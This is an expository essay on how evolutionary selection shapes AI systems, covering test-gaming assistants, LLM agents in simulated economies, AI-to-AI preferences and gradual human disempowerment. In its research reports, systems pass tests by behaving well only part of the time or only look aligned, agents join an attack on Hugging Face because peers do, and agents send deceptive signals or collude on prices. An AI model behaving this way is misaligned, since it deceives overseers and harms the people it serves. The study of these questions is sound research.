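Researchers in digital evolution usually start by closing the loophole. Randomising the order of food and poison stopped simulated animals from succeeding by eating every other item, and GenProg produced working repairs after its users changed the scoring or banned certain behaviour. But someone has to notice the problem first, which is harder when an assistant flatters its users than when a simulated creature falls over. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look for exploits as an adversary would, and to watch what their programs do rather than rely on the score.

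Varying the tests makes them harder to recognise, but Ofria's organisms got past random inputs by behaving well some of the time. Repeating the test would have made this less likely to work. An organism that sped up half the time would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent tests. One that sped up 1% of the time would still pass all ten about 90% of the time, though it would gain much less. Repeated testing can therefore limit how often a system misbehaves, but it requires many more tests.

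Ofria's final solution was to measure what happened outside the test. The AI equivalent would be to judge systems by their conduct in real use and by how their advice turned out. If such checks removed a quarter of the remaining flattering assistants in each cycle, their share in the example with 1,000 assistants would fall from 31% to below 10% in five cycles. Meanwhile, users would keep getting bad advice, and someone would have to inspect their conversations, which intrudes on their privacy. Avida recorded replication rates automatically, but nobody has a comparable record of how much good an assistant does.

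Markets can sometimes test outcomes without a central inspector. An interview published by the University of Bonn (2023) about the paper by John and colleagues gives the example of a firm whose faulty performance indicators lead it to make unusable products, which would not survive competition. This works if customers can tell that a product is unusable. It works less well for flattery, which people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often mistook for objectivity.

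Better detection helps even when it is imperfect. Halving the test's error rate to 5% would raise the final share of candid assistants from 69% to 83%, and an error rate of 1% would raise it to 96%. But Eicher's simulation shows that a more accurate test can lower scores, which gives developers a reason to prefer an easier one. In Lo and Zhao's model, heavier penalties eventually favour systems that only look aligned, so they can't replace better detection.

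Someone without a stake in the results could also run a separate test that has no influence on which systems people copy. Eicher suggests external review of this kind, for instance through a government standards body. Comparing the two tests' results would show how far the main test had drifted. But once buyers used the separate test to choose products, it would become a target for selection too, so the reviewers would have to keep developing new tests.

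A case in Lehman and colleagues' collection suggests a way to preserve a good trait without testing for it. Simulated organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours but put themselves at a disadvantage. When researchers increased that disadvantage, most populations quickly stopped making the substance, but some consistently continued. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with genes needed for metabolism, so a mutation that removed one usually damaged the other. By analogy, honesty might last longer in AI systems if it depended on the same internal processes as accuracy, which buyers already reward. But developers would need to know how to create that link, and a similar link could also protect a harmful trait.

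## Whether AI agents can keep one another aligned

People can't test every AI system all the time, but AI agents that do business with one another might do some of the checking. If agents refused to deal with any agent that neglected people, neglectful agents would lose trade, and people would only have to supply the norm at the start. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tests this idea in an imaginary economy where AI agents make every decision and people control only the agents' original principles.

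### The farming game

Each agent runs a farm that grows either barley or hops. In every round it plants its crop, meets a random farm that grows the other crop, and decides whether to trade. If both agree, each gets an amount of beer that depends on its own harvest. If either refuses, neither gets any. Each agent then gives a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die each round. Agents that have invested more beer have a better chance of taking over a vacant farm, which then inherits the principles of the agent that took it over.

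Giving beer to humans benefits neither the farm that gives it nor any other farm. This is a harder case than Lo and Zhao's model, in which people can reward helpful systems and restore them after a shock. A generous farm's only protection is that others may prefer to trade with it, since each agent can read its partner's principles before deciding.

Chassang first describes a very large population with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

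dμ(x)/dt = μ(x) × (f(x) − f̄)/f̄

Here μ(x) is the share of farms of type x, f(x) is the average amount of beer that such a farm invests, and f̄ is the average over all farms. A type spreads if it invests more than the average farm and declines if it invests less.

Suppose 90% of farms are altruists, which give half their beer to humans and trade with anyone, while 10% are selfish and keep everything. If each trade yields one unit of beer, an altruist invests 0.5 and a selfish farm invests 1, so the average investment is 0.55. Selfish farms therefore grow faster, and simple altruism disappears. The selfish share initially grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.45/0.55, or about 8 percentage points per unit of time, where one unit is the time in which as many farms die as the population contains.

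### Rules about other agents' rules

Suppose instead that the generous farms are enforcers, which refuse to trade with farms that don't share. A few selfish farms among them would find almost no partners. But an altruist, which shares and trades with any farm, does at least as well as an enforcer, because enforcers trade with every farm that shares. It does slightly better when selfish farms are around, since it trades with them too. As altruists become more common, selfish farms find partners again and spread.

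A further rule could exclude farms that trade with selfish ones, but nothing would enforce that rule. However many such rules the agents have, they can drop the last one without losing any trade, and then the one before it. Chassang proves that no finite chain of such rules is evolutionarily stable if it leaves humans any beer, whereas a population of purely selfish farms is stable.

Norm enforcers avoid this problem by trading only with farms that follow all of their rules, including the rule about whom to trade with. A farm that drops any rule therefore loses them as trading partners. If 90% of farms are norm enforcers that give away half their beer, each finds a willing partner 90% of the time and invests 0.45 on average. The selfish 10% can trade only with each other, so they invest 0.1. The selfish farms' share falls by about 8 percentage points per unit of time, instead of rising by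 that amount.

This works only while selfish farms are fairly rare. If their share is u, norm enforcers grow faster only if (1 − s)(1 − u) is greater than u, which means

u < (1 − s)/(2 − s)

If the norm is to give half, the limit is one-third. Above that limit, selfish farms have enough partners among themselves, and the norm enforcers die out because of what they give to humans.

### Why repeated mutation favours selfishness

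Evolutionary stability concerns a single small invasion, but real populations are finite and new variants keep appearing. Sooner or later, several selfish mutants may arise close together, or spread by chance past the limit. Stochastic stability accounts for this possibility by describing where a population spends its time in the very long run if mutations never stop but are extremely rare.

In a population of N farms containing only norm enforcers and selfish farms, the probability that the descendants of one selfish mutant eventually take over is (2 − s)^−(N−1). The probability that the descendants of one norm enforcer take over a selfish population is ((1 − s)/(2 − s))^(N−1). With ten farms and a norm of giving half (s = 1/2), these probabilities are about 1 in 38 and 1 in 19,700. If mutations in both directions are equally common, the population follows the norm about 0.2% of the time.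 This share approaches zero as N grows.

This result gives the population's end state, but not how long it takes to get there. With 50 farms, a single selfish mutant has about a 1 in 400 million chance of taking over, so a community of norm enforcers could last a very long time if mutations were rare enough.

A less demanding norm would also be easier to sustain. If farms had to give only a tenth of their beer, norm enforcers would keep their advantage until selfish farms made up 47% of the population. With ten farms, enforcers would prevail about 28% of the time instead of 0.2%, though humans would get much less beer from each farm.

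Chassang's own solution is pragmatic enforcement, in which farms share and exclude others only when they are in a large enough majority, and otherwise behave like selfish farms. If their norm is to give half, they should not start giving until they make up at least two-thirds of the population. With that threshold, they never grow more slowly than selfish farms, whatever the mix of the two types. In the long run, a population of these two types spends at least half its time with every farm following the pragmatic norm.

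That proof also assumes that selfish farms turn pragmatic as often as pragmatic farms turn selfish. Chassang considers this optimistic, because there are far more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. As long as pragmatic enforcers are in the minority, humans get nothing from them.

### When language models ran the farms

Chassang then replaced these simple types with agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and followed short written constitutions. Each run had 100 farms, which all started with the same constitution, and lasted 100 rounds. In every round, 40 farms died and new ones took their place. There were ten runs for each of four constitutions:

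- Altruists return at least half their beer to humans.
- Enforcers also reject partners that don't commit to returning at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also reject partners that aren't selective about their own partners, or that don't demand the same selectiveness of them.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers return half their beer if their partner commits to sharing and 30% if not. They apply all their trading rules only if the average farm returned more than 40% in the last round. Otherwise, they just require a partner to return something.

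An agent's constitution was also its only memory. After each round, every agent revised its constitution to record what it had learned, such as which seeds gave the best harvest. Before each revision, there was a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one randomly chosen principle from scratch, using only the farm's latest results.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
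|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 76.5% |

Norm enforcers gave humans a larger share of the beer than ordinary enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that there was less to share, and humans received almost the same amount from both. The pragmatic version gave humans about 25% more than norm enforcers did, with almost the same rate of successful trade, because its agents were strict mainly when this didn't hold back their own growth.

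None of the constitutions stopped the decline. In the last 20 rounds, populations that had started with any of the first three gave humans only about 6% of their beer. Pragmatic enforcers gave more throughout, but the share they gave also fell. Many constitutions still mentioned people at the end, in weaker or more conditional terms, while notes about seeds and growth had displaced other commitments. Agents also kept refusing many trades after they had largely stopped sharing, so the norm still prevented trades even though people had lost most of the benefit from it.

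Random rewriting, rather than selection, may have caused most of this decline. Each constitution had room for ten principles, so the rewriting replaced any given principle in about 2.5% of farms per round. If no rewritten principle mentioned sharing, and nothing else changed, only about 8% of farms would still have the original sharing rule after 100 rounds. If farms had also spread purely by chance, humans would have received about 18% of the beer over the whole run. Altruists gave less than this, which suggests that selection worked against them, while all three kinds of enforcer gave more.

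This rewriting belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Making the sharing rule impossible to edit might therefore have helped people more than any rule about trading partners. Chassang chose high rates of death and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper to run, so the results don't show how fast norms would erode in a real population.

The ranking was fairly similar with other models. When agents ran on the open model Qwen3-8B, the share given to humans rose from 16.9% for altruists to 34.4% for pragmatic enforcers. OpenAI's older GPT-5-mini produced the same order in a single run. In another run, where rewriting could affect existing principles but not empty slots, norm enforcers did slightly worse than ordinary enforcers, but pragmatic enforcers still came first.

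### Selecting cages instead of hens

In the farming game, each farm grows or shrinks according to its own results. Animal breeders have sometimes done better by selecting whole groups rather than individual animals. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that a farmer who breeds only the best layers can end up with fewer eggs, because the most productive hens are also the most aggressive, and they peck and even cannibalise their neighbours.

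*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding experiment with White Leghorn hens that began in 1982. The daughters of each cockerel lived together (nine to a cage, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*), and the breeders kept or rejected each family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%. The average number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. By the end, the group-housed hens survived about as well as unselected hens that lived alone, whose mortality was 9.1%. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

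The Price equation can separate the two levels of selection. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies this version to companies that employ both people and AI agents. In the notation used earlier, and leaving out transmission, it is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)]

where W and Z are a group's average growth and average trait. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

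Imagine two teams of ten AI agents. One team has eight helpful agents and two selfish ones, and the other has two helpful and eight selfish. In the first team, a helpful agent leaves 1.5 copies on average and a selfish one 1.7. In the second, the figures are 0.9 and 1.1. Selfish agents leave more copies in both teams, yet the overall share of helpful agents rises from 50% to 53%, because the more helpful team grows faster. The between-group term is 0.072, and the within-group term is −0.032.

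The gain would not last if the same teams continued, because the helpful share has already fallen from 80% to 78% in the first team and from 20% to 17% in the second. To sustain the gain, someone has to keep forming new groups that differ from one another, as Muir did by housing families together.

Relatedness makes a large difference to how well selection between groups works. In *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013) bred Japanese quail partly on group results, and body weight responded about ten times as much in groups of relatives as in random groups. Copies of one AI model are more closely related than any family of quail, so selecting between teams of copies should work well, as long as the copies behave alike.

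But the result depends on who selects the groups, and for what. Muir's hens became gentler because the breeders chose cages that did well, and pecking made a cage do worse. If groups of AI agents competed without human involvement, helping each other might benefit a group, while giving beer to humans would only slow its growth. Selection between groups could then produce agents that cooperate well with each other and ignore people.

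To use Muir's method, people themselves would have to choose between teams. A company could renew or replace a whole team of sales agents based on its revenue, customer complaints and returned goods, instead of copying whichever agent sold the most.

### Cooperation among language-model agents

Researchers have also tested whether norms of cooperation arise and last in populations of language models. An early experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), used a donor game. Twelve agents start with ten units each, and the recipient gets double what the donor gives away. Agents never meet the same partner twice, but donors see what the recipient gave last time and how earlier agents in the chain behaved. After twelve rounds, the richer half survive, and new agents write strategies after reading the survivors'.

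Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, those on GPT-4o became less generous, and those on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall. With Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern suggests that small differences in the starting norm can greatly affect later cooperation.

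Claude's gains may not have come from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the model may have tended to write more generous strategies each time. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show how to separate the two effects. They had populations of twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents do arithmetic for 25 rounds, and replaced bankrupt agents with copies of successful ones that had rewritten prompts. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In one that charged agents for the length of their output, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though the market did not reward mistakes. A third population had no market, and the researchers removed agents at random. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This change was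 not statistically significant, but rewriting alone may have improved the prompts.

More recent experiments on cooperation are less encouraging than Claude's results in the donor game. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users whose AI assistants played games in which selfishness benefits the individual but harms the group. Each user told their assistant to be either collective or selfish, and tended to copy the settings of users who earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, with welfare measured from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

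| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Small groups probably did better for the same reason that Muir's method worked. Some groups of four consist entirely of cooperative assistants by chance, and these groups earn enough for others to copy them. A group of 64 is hardly ever all cooperative.

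The size of the whole population also affects which models selection favours. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents contribute to a fund. If the fund missed its target, the agents risked losing all their remaining money. Whoever contributes least always ends up richest in a group, so when the population was just one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to skip its last payment. When the risk of loss was 90%, groups met the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random.

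When 30 agents were randomly mixed into groups and the risk was moderate or high, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. An agent's rivals were then mostly in other groups, so dragging down its own group did less to help it get ahead. This is a reason to rank agents against the whole market rather than against their own teammates.

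However, agents in these games did little to protect the norm. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent met the target in only 11 of 30 games, whereas groups of six Gemini agents never missed it. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk, so their cooperation looked more like a habit than a response to the situation. When the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered, three of those four gave far less in the games without risk.

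Selecting groups of language-model agents may help, as it did with hens. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts evolved towards selfishness under individual selection but stayed cooperative under group selection. A drawback is that rivalry between groups raised cooperation mainly within each group in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025).

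### Do agents know how to punish?

In laboratory games, people contribute much more to a common fund if they can pay to fine those who don't. Language models have used punishment less reliably. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend resources to destroy twice as many of a recipient's resources, populations of Claude agents became richer on average, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

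*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that agents contributed slightly less when they could punish other players, whereas the same option raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. Agents punished in one round showed little sign of retaliating in the next. Some models directed more punishment at generous players, though a larger model punished those who gave little.

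Punishment seems to have worked better in *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), where two factions of agents evolved their constitutions against each other for 30 generations. One started with instructions to contribute generously and punish free-riders, and the other with instructions to contribute little and send deceptive signals. The free-riders had to learn to contribute enough to avoid punishment. Both factions ended with almost the same score, about 0.78, which is encouraging about enforcement but less so about the influence of starting norms. The experiment had only two runs, and the score combined productivity with survival, so it doesn't show how much each side contributed.

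All of these games measure how agents treat each other. Only Chassang's farms could give to people who had nothing to offer in return. Vallinder and Hughes point out that cooperation between agents can also be harmful, for instance if agents that represent rival firms agree to keep prices high. A population that enforces its norms well could also enforce an agreement like this.

### Reading a partner's principles

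Enforcement in the farming game works only if agents can see each other's principles and those principles govern what they do. Suppose a mimic appears among norm enforcers, displaying their constitution but keeping all its beer. If no one can tell, it trades as often as they do and invests twice as much, so it spreads exactly as selfish farms do among altruists.

Now suppose partners recognise a mimic with probability d and refuse to trade with it. A rare mimic then invests 1 − d on average, while a norm enforcer invests 1 − s. Mimics die out only if

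d > s

so if the norm is to give half, partners must catch a mimic more than half the time. If the norm is to give a tenth, catching slightly more than one mimic in ten is enough. This is another reason why a modest norm might last longer than a generous one. (The calculation ignores honest farms that partners reject by mistake.)

Chassang accepts that observability is a strong assumption. Anthropic, for instance, publishes a detailed constitution for Claude, but an outsider can't easily check that Claude applies it to every decision, and a full check might expose a company's trade secrets. Agents could judge each other by past behaviour instead. In the donor game, Claude agents cooperated less when they saw only the recipient's last donation and not the earlier links in the chain, and Gemini's slight gains disappeared.

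Another approach is to let agents commit themselves through programs that others can read before they play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that language models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs in this setting. An agent that can read a rival's code may therefore still not understand what the code will do.

Agents may also persuade each other to abandon a norm. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents running on OpenAI models shared discoveries on a message board they had set up. In recorded reasoning that Chassang quotes, one agent noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, but decided to continue because "peers doing it". Another called it "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. The refusal shows that a norm can survive in some agents while others break it. But it did not stop the attack, and refusing to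 help works as a sanction only if the others need the help.

Chassang suggests training agents to recognise misconduct in other agents, keep the evidence and report it to people. An agent that refuses to take part would then be more useful, because its objection could reach someone with the power to intervene. Reporting also brings people back into the process, since someone has to read the reports and act on them.

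## Why human influence over selection may weaken

Human influence over selection could shrink even if no AI system ever escapes, because letting AI choose is often cheaper and quicker. Companies already leave many decisions to AI, including some about which AI systems to train, buy and keep. Reporting misconduct to people helps only while they still decide what to do about it.

### What AI systems favour when they choose

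During training, developers often use AI models to score new models' answers, and a badly designed score can spread an unwanted habit, like OpenAI's goblins. Other models review code, suggest tools to programmers and draw up shortlists of suppliers.

A purchasing agent that picks what its owner would have picked with more time increases the owner's influence. Delegation weakens that influence if agents consistently choose differently from how their owners would.

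Laurito and colleagues tested for such a difference in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which *PNAS* published in 2025. They adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive similar applications from different kinds of applicant. They showed language models pairs of descriptions of consumer products, academic papers and films, one written by a person and one by an AI model, and asked the models to choose. The models mostly chose the AI-written version. Human judges did so less often, which suggests that the AI-written text wasn't simply better in ways that people also notice.

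The models might have preferred AI writing in general or just their own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models tend to favour their own output when they evaluate text. Researchers can separate the two preferences by comparing how several models respond to each other's writing. For example, model A might choose its own text over a person's 80% of the time and model B's text over a person's 70% of the time, while model B chooses A's text 75% of the time and its own 65%. Both models favour A's writing over B's by ten points, so neither shows an extra preference for its own text, yet both prefer AI writing to human writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined the results of *AI-AI Bias* in this way and found no detectable preference for a model's own text.

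If models share a taste for AI-written text, that is less of a threat to competition between developers, since a company's purchasing agents would not automatically favour that company's other products. But it puts anyone who writes without AI at a disadvantage. A shopkeeper can avoid this by having a model write the adverts, but the person who used to write them then loses that work. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also favour AI as a subject, for instance by recommending AI-related options to people who ask for advice.

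Shopping agents have other habits that their owners may not share. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues had models choose products on a mock shopping site. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, and were less likely to choose products tagged "sponsored" and more likely to choose endorsed ones. Updating the model could reshuffle the products' market shares. In Magentic Marketplace, a market that Microsoft researchers simulated the same year, customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents and strongly favoured the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality.

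If a customer's AI agent accepts the first offer it receives, the customer is selecting for fast businesses, even if the customer doesn't care about speed. The agent's developer can also change what thousands of customers buy with a single update, so some of the customers' influence passes to the developer, and human influence is concentrated among fewer people.

The effect on selection depends on how many choices people keep. Suppose a candid assistant competes with a flattering one whose developer uses AI to write the adverts. Among human buyers, the candid assistant's growth factor is higher by 0.2, but among AI purchasing agents it is lower by 0.1. If people make a share h of the purchases, the candid assistant gains ground only if 0.2h is greater than 0.1(1 − h), which means that h must be above one-third. More generally, if its advantage among people is a and its disadvantage among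 agents is b, the condition is

h > b/(a + b)

If the agents liked candour as much as their owners did, the candid assistant would gain ground however few purchases people made themselves.

### How much of AI development people still steer

AI developers have started to publish figures on how much of their own work they delegate to AI. At Google, AI wrote 25% of new code in 2024 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, suggests that AI does less alone. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), a Russian news article about the report. Staff delegated 11.9% of changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, and a person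 checked every change before release.

Two figures five months apart are not enough to predict when AI will handle most changes alone. The delegated share would reach half in about three and a half years if it kept rising by 0.88 percentage points a month, but in about 16 months if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

The 88% measures human work on code, which is only loosely related to control over selection. An engineer can correct a line without having a say in which model the company releases. The report found that people remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong, and these decisions shape the next model more than code corrections do. It also found no significant acceleration of AI research, based partly on a survey of 12 senior staff. The company's index of Gemini's abilities had risen by 0.118 points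 a month since April, up from 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, sounded more confident a month later. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he credited self-improvement for the models' recent leap in capabilities and promised that humans would keep overseeing the process.

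OpenAI's agents are also doing more alone. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October they completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

People can delegate nearly all of this work and still control the outcome if they decide what counts as success. Schmid explains in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that today's self-improving agents can rewrite their prompts and tools, but work best when an outside test they can't change scores the results. Human influence would shrink much faster if AI also wrote the tests and people approved them without understanding them. This may happen soon. iXBT cites a survey in which specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement,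 in which AI builds its own successors, to begin within three to twelve months.

### Gradual disempowerment

People outside AI labs also steer AI through what they buy and how they vote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this influence depends more than most people realise on the economy and the state needing people.

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human work and cooperation. A company, for example, needs staff who are healthy enough to work and customers who can pay. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% for over a century.

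If AI can do almost any job, this link weakens. Competition pushes firms to delegate to AI, as in Hendrycks's scenario, and wages stop being people's main source of income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay taxes and social contributions on human workers but not on AI, which speeds up the change. People also have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon replace, so even jobs that AI can't yet do may run short of trained people.

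People could lose influence in this way while growing richer. Suppose people spend 90% of all money and AI systems spend 10%, and then human spending grows by 2% a year and AI spending by 20%. After 20 years, people spend 49% more than at the start, but their share of all spending has fallen to 26%. If shares of spending matched shares of purchases in the earlier example, the candid assistant would start losing ground after about 18 years. In a harsher scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford basic necessities.

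Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight and staff offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives off AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a source such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. Replacing police and soldiers with AI would also remove the chance that security forces side with protesters.

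The argument about culture is explicitly evolutionary. Harmful ideas have often spread, but an idea that ruined the people who believed it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and learn from cultural material on their own, an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered later models' training data. Unrelated models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

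### Could people stop the drift?

People who notice their influence weakening may struggle to restore it by using one system to repair another. For example, they could elect a government that taxes AI and shares out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies with growing profits can also spend them on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Countries that hold back AI to protect their citizens' influence may fall behind others.

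Owning shares in AI companies might protect some people, but wealth does not always preserve power. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs during it.

Loyal AI advisers are a more promising remedy. They could warn people about what was happening and bargain for them at machine speed. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their proposals, but think that aligning each AI system with its user would not be enough. A manager's assistant might accurately explain that replacing staff with AI will weaken everyone's influence in the long run, and the manager might still do it because competitors are. The developers in the safety race described earlier face the same problem, and better advice doesn't solve it without some way to make everyone hold back.

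History gives some support to the idea that states serve the people they need, but other things protect people too. Many democracies pay generous pensions to people who have stopped working, partly because pensioners vote, and Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil in 1969. However, neither case involves a state that could manage without nearly all of its people. Pensioners have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still taxes its workers. Norway's institutions were also strong before it found oil, which suggests that laws protecting human influence will be easier to establish while governments still need human workers.

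### Bostrom's case for a single authority

Governments could agree to limit competition, but any that broke the agreement might grow faster than the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he argued against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good.

Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" describes two ways evolution could eliminate what people value, both in a future where minds can run on computers. In one, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because this makes them more efficient, until none of them is conscious. In the other, agents that only work outcompete agents that spend time on art, humour and friendship. People may have evolved a taste for such activities partly because the activities impressed mates and allies. If a mind could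 prove its abilities with less effort, for example with a certificate, the activities would no longer be worth the time they take.

Bostrom argues that we have no strong reason to rule out either outcome, though he predicts neither. If evolution tends that way, he argues, the only way to avoid long-run disaster is to control it. He thinks this would require a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

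An authority with rivals could tax agents that only work and subsidise those that live well, but its economy would probably grow more slowly than theirs. If it grew by 9% a year and a rival of the same initial size grew by 10%, the rival would be about 2.5 times as large after one century and 96 times as large after five centuries. A singleton could keep the policy because it has no rivals to overtake it. It could be a world government, an alliance or a moral code that everyone enforces. Müller and colleagues propose centralised control over AI reproduction, which would be a limited version of the same idea.

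In *What is a singleton?* (2006), Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A bad one would be extremely hard to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that freer neighbours have helped undermine totalitarian regimes by showing their subjects and leaders a better alternative. A world state would have no such neighbours. It would also attract people who want power, and might rely on AI systems that nobody outside it could inspect.

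Selection could also continue inside the singleton. A single authority removes competition between states, but it still has to judge AI systems by proxies. If its departments kept the AI systems that gave the most welcome reports, it could end up steering evolution with bad information.

Good values also may not have to lose to competition. In a 2012 essay, "Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading", Carl Shulman argued that a civilisation that cares about happiness could expand as fast as any other and pursue happiness later. Patient agents would then grow at 10% too, because they would postpone the activities that slow them down. This works only if their values stay the same while they wait. Agents that copied their values exactly could meet that condition, but today's AI models often change when developers retrain them. Bostrom's argument therefore applies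 better to lineages whose values can drift than to ones that can preserve them.

Even if Bostrom is right, human evolution is slow enough that people may not need a singleton yet, and governments can make limited agreements while they learn more. But AI generations last months, and an authority that forms only after fast-growing systems have become powerful might be unable to restrain them.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary unit

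Bostrom treats evolution as a contest between separate agents. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) consider whether humans and AI might instead become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit.

The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares the idea to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. One of those microbes became the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy but have lost most of their genes and can't live by themselves. The merger was a great success for both lineages, but a person in the mitochondrion's position might not consider it a success.

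People who depend on AI would form a new individual with it only if the two varied, reproduced and passed on their organisation as a unit, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). A dating app that influences who has children changes selection on people, but the app and the couple don't reproduce together. An AI tutor that parents handed down to each child, along with what it had learned from earlier generations, would come closer to meeting this condition. Families with helpful tutors might then do better, and their tutors would spread with them.

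If AI systems were passed down within families, their interests could align with those of humans. Biologists expect a microbe that passes only from parent to child to harm its host less than one that can infect strangers, because the inherited microbe dies out if the family does. Today's AI systems are more like the microbe that can infect strangers. Developers can copy a model into millions of homes in a day, so an AI tutor that harmed one family could still spread to others.

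Rainey and Hochberg present their idea as speculative, and nobody has yet shown a human–AI pair that reproduces as a unit. If one emerged, asking whether humans were still steering AI would make less sense, because the AI would have partly shaped the human's preferences.

### Signs that human influence is shrinking

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to measure human influence directly. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, one could measure how much popular content people still create, and for politics, how complex laws have become. OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to report signs of self-improvement.

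Most such measures have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject fewer AI-written changes | They have stopped checking properly | The changes have improved |
| AI agents spend more money | Their owners no longer direct them | Their owners set clear goals and check the results |
| People earn less of their income from work | They are losing bargaining power | They own more shares |
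| Laws become longer | Only AI can follow them | They cover more subjects |

Good wages today are weak evidence that people will keep their economic influence. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over all tasks. Wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete.

Experiments could distinguish between the explanations in the table. To test whether reviewers are still checking, a company could secretly plant 100 faulty changes among the real ones, then remove before release any that reviewers missed. If reviewers caught 90 in spring and only 60 of an equally difficult set in autumn, their checking would have got worse, even if the AI's ordinary work had improved.

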